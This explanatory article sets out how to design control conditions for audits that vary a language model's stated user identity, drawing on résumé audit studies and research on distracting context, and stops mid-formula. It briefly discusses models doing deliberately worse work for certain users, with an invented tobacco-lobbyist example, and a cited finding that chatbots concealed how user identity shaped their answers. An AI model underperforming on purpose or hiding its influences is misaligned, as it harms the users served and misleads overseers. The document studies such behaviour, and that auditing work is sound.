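# Choosing control conditions for audits that vary a language model's stated user identity

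## What an identity audit compares and what the control condition decides

An identity audit tests whether a language model's answers depend on who its user is. The auditor gives the model the same task several times, changes only what the prompt reveals about the user, and compares the answers for accuracy, tone or safety. Researchers run these audits to look for discrimination, colder or less careful service to some groups, and deliberately bad work. What an audit can establish depends heavily on the control condition, which is the prompt whose answers the auditor uses as a baseline.

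*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of prompts that shows the basic design. In one, the user reports "unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to go to the doctor, yes or no. The other is identical except for an added line above the question, written like a note from a chatbot's memory, that gives the user's name as Tyrone. That line is the identity cue, the text that indicates to the model who the user is. A cue can also be an e-mail address, a biography or a dialect. The target identity is the one the auditor suspects the model of treating differently, and the no-cue baseline is the version with nothing about who the user is.

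If the model answers "yes" less often with the line than without it, the line changed the model's behaviour, but not necessarily because of the race or sex that "Tyrone" suggests. The longer prompt also contains a memory note, a name and a few extra words, any of which could have changed the answer.

Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that this worry is practical. They ran 14.8 million prompts on three models, computed how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the no-cue baseline, and correlated the shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled a Black user and a White user, but only about 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same group. Both figures are somewhat inflated because every shift subtracts the same baseline answer. An auditor who compared only Black names with the no-cue baseline could easily have attributed a shift to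 race when White names produce nearly the same one.

### The user, the model's role and the person in the task

Researchers also vary identities other than the user's. Some tell the model to answer as a member of a group, in which case a change in the output may only mean that the model followed the instruction. Others vary the identity of a person described in the task, such as a patient or a job applicant. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender of patients in medical exam questions and of people in professional biographies, while the user stayed anonymous.

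The difference matters because a patient's sex can be evidence about the diagnosis, whereas the sex of the doctor who types the question normally is not. Studies of patients and applicants are still quite useful for learning how models react to small edits and how to test for those reactions, but they do not show how a model treats its users.

### Precedents in hiring

The audit design comes from studies of human decision-makers. For the widely cited *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They assigned names at random, so the same résumé might carry a White-sounding name (Emily Walsh) or an African-American-sounding one (Lakisha Washington). Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent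 of those with African-American-sounding names. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but critics objected that no two actors match in every respect and that actors who know a study's purpose may let it influence their behaviour. Fictitious résumés avoid both problems, as do the prompts used to audit a language model.

Every résumé in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had a name on it, so they compared names with each other rather than comparing a name with a blank. This feature is easy to lose when adapting the design to language models.

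Random assignment established that the names caused the gap, but employers can infer more than race from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted this and tested two rival explanations. If employers were reacting to social class, names common among children of better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan took mothers' education from Massachusetts birth certificates and found that its correlation with callbacks was slightly or moderately negative within each combination of race and sex. If employers disliked unusual names, more common names should have drawn more callbacks, but they did not do so systematically.

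The test for class is incomplete because birth certificates record who bears a name, not what employers believe about that person. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 names. Respondents attributed less education, lower incomes and a lower social class to people with Black and Hispanic names than to people with White names. The gap in perceived class between Black and White names persisted even when the researchers stated the person's degree, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. Researchers can't simply switch to names with a weaker class signal, because this can weaken the race signal too. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers favour it, as with Jalen and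 Nia.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave the problem a general form. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about every relevant background feature, and so differ only in the factor under study. Let Z stand for the manipulated text, with the value 1 or 0, and let B stand for what reader i believes about the background. The condition is then

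B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every reader i.

If it fails, the measured difference has no necessary relation to the effect that the researcher wanted to measure.

Changing one stated attribute easily changes readers' beliefs about other attributes. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the plainest version, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background features the researchers checked. For example, readers of the "democracy" version thought the country richer and more likely to be mostly Christian and an American ally. Adding details about trade and alliances narrowed the differences on those and closely related features, but barely changed the others. In another experiment, on welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya, a statement about the applicant's quality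 as a worker brought most beliefs closer together, but readers still differed on whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

Names in human text are associated with race, class and age, and a language model trained on that text is likely to learn these associations. Changing the user's name in a prompt may therefore affect the answer through any of the three. Social scientists call such an edit a compound treatment, because it changes several things at once and its effect can't be attributed to one of them. Adding a line about the user's degree holds at most one of these attributes fixed.

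### What a third condition can change

Some hiring researchers have partly addressed this problem by adding conditions. The sociologists Michael Wallace and Bradley Wright sent out 9,600 résumés, most of which mentioned a student religious group. Wright reported in Christianity Today's *Your Faith Might Cost You Your Next Job* (2014) that résumés with a generic student group drew about 20 responses per hundred, while those with a Muslim group drew 12.6. The researchers also invented a religion, "Wallonian", named after a region of Belgium, and the response rate for its supposed adherents was between those two.

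In the Southern half of the project, Muslim résumés drew a response in 10.7 per cent of cases, Wallonian ones in 13.0 per cent, and the generic group in more than 16.5 per cent (The Algemeiner, 2014). The response rate for Wallonians, whose religion does not exist, was therefore at least 3.5 points below that of the generic group, and the rate for Muslims was a further 2.3 points lower. Religion News Service (2014) put the Southern sample at 3,200 résumés, or about 400 for each of the eight conditions if they were equal in size, which makes 2.3 points roughly one standard error of the difference. On this measure alone, the Southern data are not enough to distinguish a penalty on Muslims from a penalty on any unfamiliar religion. Wallace attributed the Wallonians' low response rate to "a fear of the unknown".

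Jacquemet and Yannelis (2012), in *Indiscriminate Discrimination*, used a similar device in Chicago, sending identical résumés under Anglo-Saxon names, African-American names and foreign names whose origin most Americans could not identify. The Anglo-Saxon names drew nearly one third more callbacks than the other two kinds. In the working-paper version (2011), they reported no statistically significant difference between the African-American and foreign names. They concluded that employers treated everyone outside the majority worse. Without the foreign names, the experiment would have looked like evidence of discrimination against African-Americans specifically. Devos reported a comparable pattern in a 2026 experiment with recruiters, who gave lower interview ratings to candidates whose religious position they could identify. The penalty did not differ between Christians, Muslims and atheists.

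### The controls available to an auditor

Extra conditions are cheaper in an audit of a language model, since each costs only more prompts. Suppose that an auditor suspects a model of solving arithmetic problems less accurately for tobacco lobbyists, because its training has given it a disposition against the tobacco industry. The example is invented. The auditor could run the same problems under each of these conditions:

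| Condition | What the auditor does | Example | What the condition captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-cue baseline | Gives the problem with nothing about the user | The problem alone | Ordinary performance |
| Rerun baseline | Samples the unchanged prompt again | The same problem, a second time | The model's own randomness |
| Paraphrase baseline | Rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning | "Find the sum" for "Add these numbers" | Sensitivity to wording |
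| Distractor | Adds irrelevant text that says nothing about the user's identity | "The lift is under repair this week." | The effect of extra text |
| Placebo identity | Adds a statement about the user, in the form of the cue, that should not affect the task | "The user is a librarian." | The effect of any statement about the user |
| Matched-salience control | Adds an identity as noticeable as the target, without the suspect feature | "The user is an undertaker." | The effect of a striking identity |
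| Target identity | Adds the identity under suspicion | "The user is a tobacco lobbyist." | All effects of the cue together |

Salience means how strongly a cue stands out to the model, whether because it is rare, famous, emotionally charged or politically sensitive. An undertaker is an unusual user with an emotionally charged job, but one that attracts little disapproval. The auditor would have to check whether the job stands out to the model as much as tobacco lobbying does.

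The auditor can also vary the task. A negative-control task is one that the suspected mechanism could not affect. If the auditor suspects only that the model gives lobbyists poor help with arguments about smoking, arithmetic can serve as a negative control. A drop in arithmetic scores would then suggest a general disturbance in the model's performance.

One librarian and one undertaker may also be unrepresentative, so an auditor can run many control edits and compare the target edit's effect with the distribution of theirs, called the reference distribution. Yang and colleagues liken choosing this distribution to choosing a control condition in any other experiment, in that the right choice depends on the text and the task. When a cue adds a line, a distractor of similar length is a natural control. A dialect cue rewrites the request itself, so a paraphrase is a closer match.

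### Splitting a gap into parts

Let T0 be the model's mean accuracy at the no-cue baseline, T1 with the distractor, T2 with the placebo identity, T3 with the matched-salience control and T4 with the target identity. The total gap then splits as follows:

T4 − T0 = (T1 − T0) + (T2 − T1) + (T3 − T2) + (T4 − T3)

Suppose the accuracies are 80, 78, 77, 75 and 74 per cent. Answers to the lobbyist are then 6 points less accurate than answers to a user who reveals nothing. Extra text accounts for 2 of those points, a statement about the user for 1 more, and a striking identity for another 2. The remaining point, the difference between the undertaker and the lobbyist, is the targeted effect, T4 − T3.

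The middle terms cancel, so the sum would hold for any five numbers, including results from badly chosen controls. Its interpretation depends on how well the conditions are matched. If lobbyists are more noticeable to the model than undertakers, some of the last point comes from that difference in salience. If mentioning an undertaker disturbs the model for reasons specific to undertakers, T3 is too low and the true targeted effect is larger than 1 point. Each condition also replaces the previous line instead of adding to it, so reading T2 − T1 as the effect of describing the user assumes that the librarian line and the lift line disturb the model equally just by being there.

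A rerun adds no term to the sum, because its expected accuracy is the same as T0. It shows how much two measurements of the same condition can differ by chance. With 1,000 separate problems per condition, the standard error of the difference between T3 and T4 would be about 2 points, twice the targeted effect in the example. Using the same problems in both conditions usually reduces this error.

The split also works only for averages such as accuracy, not for the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the model's answer changes after an edit. An answer can flip between the first and second conditions and flip back in the third, so the flip rates for successive steps do not add up to the flip rate between the first and last conditions.

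### Which claim needs which control

"Users who state this identity get worse answers than users who state nothing" is a claim about T4 − T0. Testing it requires enough data to rule out chance, but no placebo or matched control. The lobbyist in the example is 6 points worse off whatever the cause, so a company that runs such a chatbot has reason to care. The cause affects the remedy, however. Removing notes about users from the chatbot's prompts would recover all 6 points, whereas removing the model's bias against the tobacco industry would recover only 1.

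The claim "the model singles this group out" is about T4 − T3. The gap between the target and the no-cue baseline, T4 − T0, cannot establish or refute it. That gap could be large even if the model performed just as badly for the undertaker. It could also be zero when the model does single out lobbyists. If statements about the user generally raised accuracy by 3 points and lobbyists lost those 3 points again, T4 would equal T0. An intermediate claim, such as "the model serves this group worse than ordinary users who also say who they are", requires T4 − T2.

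Even a well-measured targeted effect does not establish intent. Economists distinguish employers who dislike a group from employers who use group membership as a proxy for skills they cannot see. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that neither account fitted all their results, and suggested that busy employers might stop reading a résumé when they see an African-American name. Any of the three would produce a gap in callbacks. Similarly, a model may do worse for a group because of associations in its training text, without anything like a goal of harming anyone, so an accusation of sabotage needs further evidence.

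Whether the model should adapt to the user is a separate question. A pregnant user who asks about a medicine should get a different answer from other users, and the targeted effect would then be a sign of competence. Yang and colleagues therefore limit their method to detecting sensitivity and leave its appropriateness to other arguments. For some requests, it is hard to tell whether adapting is appropriate. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only hinted at it, and that the chatbots obscured this influence when users asked. Some users want recommendations that fit who they are, so a difference in recommendations is not enough to determine whether the model served them badly.

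Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user's identity. Their medical questions concern symptoms for which the advice should not vary with race or gender, their salary questions include every legitimate determinant of pay, and their legal questions concern laws that apply to everyone. An auditor who finds a difference between groups on such questions can call it bias without first deciding how much personalisation users want.

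## How irrelevant context changes a model's output

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the performance lost to irrelevant context ranged from nothing to most of a language model's score, and in a few cases the added text seemed to help. An auditor who uses a distractor therefore can't rely on the common assumption that any irrelevant context makes a model perform worse, or subtract a standard penalty from every gap between an identity cue and the no-cue baseline.

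Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic word problems and found that models solved fewer of them. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, ran the same test set, GSM-IC, on newer open models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the extra sentence cut accuracy from 66 to 38 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 64 to 47 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In another version of the test, which scored only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, Llama-3.1-70B lost 17 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost 6, although the models are almost the same size, at 70 and 72 billion parameters.

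### Noise across many tasks

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They posed each question alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9 per cent with random documents, 20 per cent with random chats and 38 per cent with hard negatives. The largest fall was 81 per cent, for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with hard negatives.

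Much of that last figure comes from Lee and colleagues' choice of average. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary mean. The mean of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45 per cent, and with random documents the fall is 25 per cent instead of 64.

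The effect also varied between tasks and models. A random document barely changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on one set of search questions (65.6 to 65.1 per cent) but lowered its score on an airline customer-service test from 52 to 40. On a test that requires combining several documents, a random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 3 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 29.

One of the datasets, BBQ, measures social bias, which is close to what identity audits measure. Lee and colleagues write that random distractors reduced Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on it from 94.0 to 60.5. In their results table, however, 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, while the scores with random documents and random chats are 90.0 and 84.0. An auditor who relied on the text would greatly overestimate how much unrelated material affects answers about social groups.

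### What happens inside the model

Kukreja and colleagues traced how an irrelevant sentence interferes with an answer. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 while the others stay the same, its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7.

The running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", for which the correct next token is "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues put different texts in front of it and recorded how the logit of "Berlin" changed. They distinguish five classes of context:

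| Class | Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (asserts a wrong answer) | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact, different subject) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
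| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

The longer irrelevant sentence harmed the model's answer nearly as much as a false statement about the capital, while a random word had very little effect. The fact about France helped even though it contained no information about Germany, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

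These numbers are for one question. Averaged over all the facts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct token's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 in Mistral-7B, 0.53 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.38 in GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. A lower logit affects the output less if the logits of rival tokens also fall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct token's lead over its strongest rival shrank by only 0.28.

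The interference involves attention heads, components that collect information from earlier positions in the text and add it to the computation at a later one. The last position matters most, because the model predicts the next token from there. Kukreja and colleagues followed the irrelevant sentence through several stages:

1. Early in the computation, the model attaches associated information to "Germany". The irrelevant sentence leaves this almost unchanged, although the model attaches associations to "Computers" as well.
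2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position.
3. Heads that look for a suitable answer largely ignore the sentence. They give unrelated filler about 1 per cent of their attention, compared with 19 to 27 per cent for a correct answer stated in the prompt.
4. Another group, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, shifts part of its attention to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then promote words such as "Computers" and contribute less to "Berlin".

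In the intrusion heads, the irrelevant sentence contributes almost nothing for or against "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" falls because the rest of the prompt, mainly the question, contributes less. Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same number of tokens. In that comparison, the heads still promoted the distracting words, but much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. This suggests that much of the loss comes from having any text before the question.

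To test whether these heads cause errors, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them in each model, roughly 1 per cent of all its heads, from passing the added context to the last position. They had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, then tested them on four other tasks: two kinds of arithmetic problem, questions that require two Wikipedia passages, and questions about biomedical abstracts. On average, blocking the heads recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to the distracting text. That average uses a figure of 63 per cent for the biomedical task, but an appendix that compares all the interventions under the same conditions gives 45 per cent, which would lower the average to about 52.

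A more drastic intervention replaced everything the model had computed at one layer for the last position with the corresponding values from a run without the distracting text. This recovered 98 per cent, but it is useful only for diagnosis because it requires that run.

The models are mostly small, open and fairly old. The blocking experiment used four models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. The replacement experiment was the only one that Kukreja and colleagues ran on models with 70 billion parameters or more. Their work is good evidence that irrelevant text can weaken an answer without supplying a competing one, but current chatbots may handle such text differently.

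### Length

A sentence added to a prompt makes it longer, introduces a topic, occupies a position and carries a meaning. An auditor who wants a matched distractor needs to know which of these affect the model's output.

Length is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can pad a prompt with text that has almost no content. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid a passage containing the answer among repetitions of a filler text that begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue." They also ran versions with random Wikipedia passages and with "hard" distractors, passages on the topic of the question that do not contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one of their four question sets, Natural Questions, with 200 questions per condition:

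| Model | Filler, 4,000 tokens | Filler, 128,000 tokens | Random passages, 128,000 tokens | Hard distractors, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 30.5 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |

Using 32 times as much text changed Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy by 1.5 points on one question set, which is within the range of chance. Its accuracy stayed level or rose slightly on the other three. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 16.5 points, so length alone can greatly reduce some models' accuracy.

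Other researchers have tried to remove content altogether by masking the added tokens, which hides them from the model's attention but leaves a gap where they stood. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, still lost at least 7.9 per cent of their performance with 30,000 masked tokens, and concludes that length itself is harmful. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this conclusion. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. The paper attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking creates between positions, which models never encounter in training.

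The second argument is stronger, since visible filler is much closer to what models normally read, but it does not show that all padding is harmless. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent without padding, 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, and only 36.0 per cent with the same amount of blank space. About 2,000 tokens of blank space had no such effect. The kind of filler also mattered in *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), a study of models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Extra mask tokens lowered one model's score by up to 27 points, while a row of dots lowered it by at most 10. A second model reacted to both in much the same way.

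Most identity cues are only a sentence or two long, so tests with thousands of tokens are more relevant to audits that supply a long record of a user's past conversations. For short cues, it is more useful that Kukreja and colleagues varied the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens and found that the drop in the correct answer's logit levelled off at about 50. A few extra words may still make a difference below that length.

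### Topical similarity

Lee and colleagues measured how closely each distractor resembled its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, which suggests that the models reasoned more because the text looked useful. But the comparison pooled random documents, random chats and hard negatives, which another model had written to serve as distractors. The most similar groups probably contained mostly hard negatives, so some of the effect may come from misleading content rather than from similarity. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) also cites work in which lengthy irrelevant context made the reasoning shorter, so irrelevant context does not always lengthen it.

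Gao and colleagues controlled similarity more directly by keeping the length fixed and replacing filler with hard distractors. With 128,000 tokens of context, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0 per cent of Natural Questions correctly when all the distracting text was filler, 45.5 per cent when a tenth of it was hard distractors, and 32.5 per cent when all of it was. They report that the first tenth caused 58 per cent of the total loss, though these three accuracies give 63 per cent. If accuracy had fallen steadily as hard distractors replaced filler, the first tenth would have caused 10 per cent of the loss.

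They explain the steep start by the way attention works. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so whatever one passage gains, the others lose. If a proportion p of the distracting text is hard, the share of attention that goes to the passage with the answer is roughly

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the weight the distracting text would receive if it were all filler, b is the weight it would receive if it were all hard, and c is the weight of the rest of the prompt, each relative to the weight of the answer passage. Gao and colleagues measured the attention heads that retrieve information in Llama-3.1-8B and estimated that a token in a hard passage received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. When a tenth of the distracting text is hard, the hard text and the filler contribute in the ratio 0.1 × 340 to 0.9 × 1, so the hard text already receives about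 97 per cent of the attention that goes to distractors. Making more of the text hard lowers α further, but by less and less.

The phrase "the first tenth" can mislead auditors, because a tenth of 128,000 tokens is about a hundred passages, far more text than any identity cue. With 4,000 tokens of context, replacing the first tenth of the filler barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same questions, from 89.0 to 89.5 per cent. The experiment shows that closely related text competes for attention much more strongly than filler, but not that one related sentence is enough to make an answer wrong.

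Similar text can even help, as the fact about France did. The effect probably depends on the task. A model completing a fact from memory can use a related fact as a worked example, whereas a model looking for an answer among documents may take it from a related passage instead of the correct one.

### Position

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) varied the position of the passage containing the answer and the number of distractors, which they kept the same length as that passage. Their 1.9-billion-parameter model was most accurate when the answer passage was next to the question and least accurate when it was between distractors. With the answer passage furthest from the question, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.7 per cent with one distractor to 37.8 per cent with four. With a distractor and no answer passage, accuracy was 19.4 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for the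 question alone.

Kukreja and colleagues, by contrast, found that position made little difference. When they moved the irrelevant text to the end of the prompt or into the middle of the question, the drop in the correct logit stayed within the margin of error. The two results are compatible, because Gu and colleagues' model had to find the answer in a longer text, where distractors can separate the answer from the question. An auditor can't tell in advance which case a given task resembles, but keeping the position constant takes no extra effort.

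### Content

Irrelevant text can also shift answers in a particular direction, which matters for audits of tone or opinion. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) asked models to respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. Before each statement, they inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a musical genre or a US president. They repeated the test with 40 combinations of wording for each paragraph so that the result would not depend on a single prompt.

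The main results come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified so that it rarely refuses to answer. Paragraphs about a table, a bottle, a cup and a plate each moved the model about 1 point to the right on the economic axis. Paragraphs about a sink and a chair moved it by 0.7 and 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The paragraph about Donald Trump moved it 5.3 points to the right, and the one about Barack Obama moved it 1.6 points to the left. In Mistral models, the paragraphs about objects generally had little effect.

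The measured effect of a paragraph depends on the baseline. Compared with no paragraph, the one about Bill Clinton had no effect on the economic axis (−0.07). The paragraphs about the six objects moved the model 0.9 points to the right on average, so compared with them, the Clinton paragraph moved it about 1 point to the left. D'Avenia and Basile did not test that difference, but it shows how an audit with only a no-text baseline can miss an effect that would appear in a comparison with distractor text.

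It is unclear why a paragraph about a table has this effect. In some outputs the model used the object as an analogy for the political question, and in others it answered as though it were the object, for example by declaring that a sink has no moral opinions. D'Avenia and Basile did not test meaningless filler of the same length, so it is impossible to tell from their results whether the effect came from the meaning of the paragraphs or just from the presence of extra text.

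### How far the general claim holds

There is good evidence across many models and tasks that irrelevant context can degrade performance, but it does not always do so. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy stayed almost the same with filler, even at 128,000 tokens, and with random Wikipedia passages on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two passages, its accuracy fell to 69 per cent with 128,000 tokens of random passages, compared with 90 per cent with filler. Even a robust model can therefore be sensitive to irrelevant context on a harder task.

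Training, as well as model size, affects how much irrelevant context lowers accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes a test in which irrelevant documents lowered factual accuracy by 30 to 40 per cent. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant context, the loss was 10 per cent. The test may exaggerate the problem. Its prompt began with four worked examples whose documents supported the answers, which could have led the model to look for the fifth answer in documents that didn't contain it.

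The newest proprietary models in these experiments are Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from 2025. Stronger models have since appeared, and a stray sentence may well harm their performance less. The results for Qwen3-Next-80B suggest this, but they come from questions with short factual answers and provide little evidence about tone, advice or long pieces of work.

Stable accuracy also doesn't establish that a model is robust. *The Illusion of Robustness* reports that irrelevant context can change individual predictions even when overall accuracy stays about the same. For example, if a distractor turns 50 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but the flip rate is at least 10 per cent.

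### Choosing a distractor

A distractor should match the identity cue as closely as possible. If the cue is short, the distractor should also match its token count, since length seems to matter most in the first 50 tokens. The distractor should be ordinary, readable text, because a random word may change the output less than a sentence does, and long stretches of blank space or masked tokens may change it more.

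The irrelevant sentence should appear in the same place and format as the identity cue. If the cue is a memory note above the question, "The lift is under repair this week" should be one too. A note about the user's cat would be a placebo identity instead, because it gives information about the user.

It takes more thought to find a distractor that is as closely related to the task as the identity statement is. If the task is an arithmetic problem, "The user is a tobacco lobbyist" is unrelated to it, and so is a sentence about a broken lift. A sentence about a lift that holds eight people would be a poor match, because the model might use the eight in its calculation. If the task is a question about the risks of smoking, the lobbyist statement is on topic and the broken lift is not. A better distractor there would be "Tobacco grows best in warm climates", which mentions the subject but doesn't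 help answer the question.

A single irrelevant sentence is a weak baseline, because mentioning a table and mentioning a chair had different effects on the same model. An auditor should use several distractors and choose them before seeing any results. By default, Kukreja and colleagues chose the most damaging irrelevant sentence for each question, and the measured harm shrank when they chose at random. Choosing the most damaging sentence is reasonable when searching for a mechanism, but in an audit it would make the distractor baseline too low and could hide a real effect of the identity cue.

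The auditor has to measure the distractor's effect on the same model and task as the identity cue, because the effect reported in another study could differ in size or even direction. Flip rates are worth recording as well as accuracy.

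## Separating the identity from the wording that carries it

Some identity edits replace words already in the prompt instead of adding new ones, as when an auditor changes every "he" in a case description to "she". The closest control for such edits is a paraphrase.

In *Compared to What?* (May 2026), Yang and colleagues made this comparison on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed a small model's answers on 14.9 per cent of the questions, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed them on 14.1 per cent. An auditor with only the first figure could have reported that gender affects one diagnosis in seven, even though a harmless rewording changed almost as many answers.

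### Why every edit is a compound treatment

A user's name is a compound treatment because it can suggest race, class and age together. An edit that changed only one attribute would still be compound, because it would also change the wording. A prompt can convey that a patient is female through the word "female", the abbreviation "28F", a first name or a dozen pronouns. Each option changes the tokens and grammar differently, and the model may react to those changes as well as to the patient's gender.

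Epidemiologists have a similar problem with treatments that people can carry out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity", and *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for months while others soon stop, and some also give their babies other food. The effect on a baby's weight at three months therefore depends on which version of breastfeeding the researcher means.

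Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that prompt edits violate it, and list three remedies from research on causation. A researcher can define the treatment so precisely that any remaining variation doesn't matter, vary the version and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues chose a form of the third, testing whether an edit changes the output more than rewording alone would.

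Comparing the edit with a paraphrase controls for wording but not for other attributes that the edit suggests. If changing a name affects answers more than a paraphrase does, the cause could still be class rather than race. It could also be that the prompt now describes a different person, whereas a paraphrase describes the same one. Testing that possibility requires a placebo identity.

### Three baselines

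The simplest baseline is to rerun the same prompt. Yang and colleagues sampled each unchanged prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the model's output is). Any effect of identity should at least exceed the differences among these samples.

A model's decisions can differ considerably between identical runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, had six models make decisions about fictional patients, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. Depending on the model, between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of pairs of runs differed on a given decision. For their main model, the rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the differences in three of four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through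 a company's servers still gave different decisions in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. An auditor therefore has to measure how often identical runs differ on each decision, using the audit's settings.

Yang and colleagues prefer the second baseline, a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the identity edit. To measure the share of text changed, they counted the tokens the identity edit inserted, deleted or replaced and divided by the number of tokens in the original. Another model, GPT-5.2, then paraphrased the original, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. In one 58-token message about arm pain, swapping the gender changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

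The third baseline is a fixed irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. For one set of medical cases, it was "A family member came with me to the appointment." This sentence is not perfectly neutral, because a patient who needs company may be more seriously ill. The sentence for professional biographies, "This profile has been viewed", is less open to that objection.

Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases to different degrees to test whether the amount of changed text affects the flip rate. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 per cent on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 per cent on whether the patient should visit a clinic. It stayed flat on a third question, about tests and referrals, to which the model nearly always answered yes.

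A poorly matched baseline can make an effect of rewording in general look specific to one edit. In a later experiment, one edit added exclamations and words such as "really" to the medical cases, changing about half of the tokens in a typical case. On the question about managing at home, this edit flipped a 70-billion-parameter model's answers 10 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, but only 2 points more often than the matched paraphrase.

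### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the number of changed answers divided by the number of items. On the 919 exam questions, a flip rate of 14.9 per cent is 137 changed answers. This measure misses any change too small to alter the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 80 to 60 per cent.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detects such changes by comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k before the edit, Q(k) its probability afterwards, and M(k) the average of the two. Then

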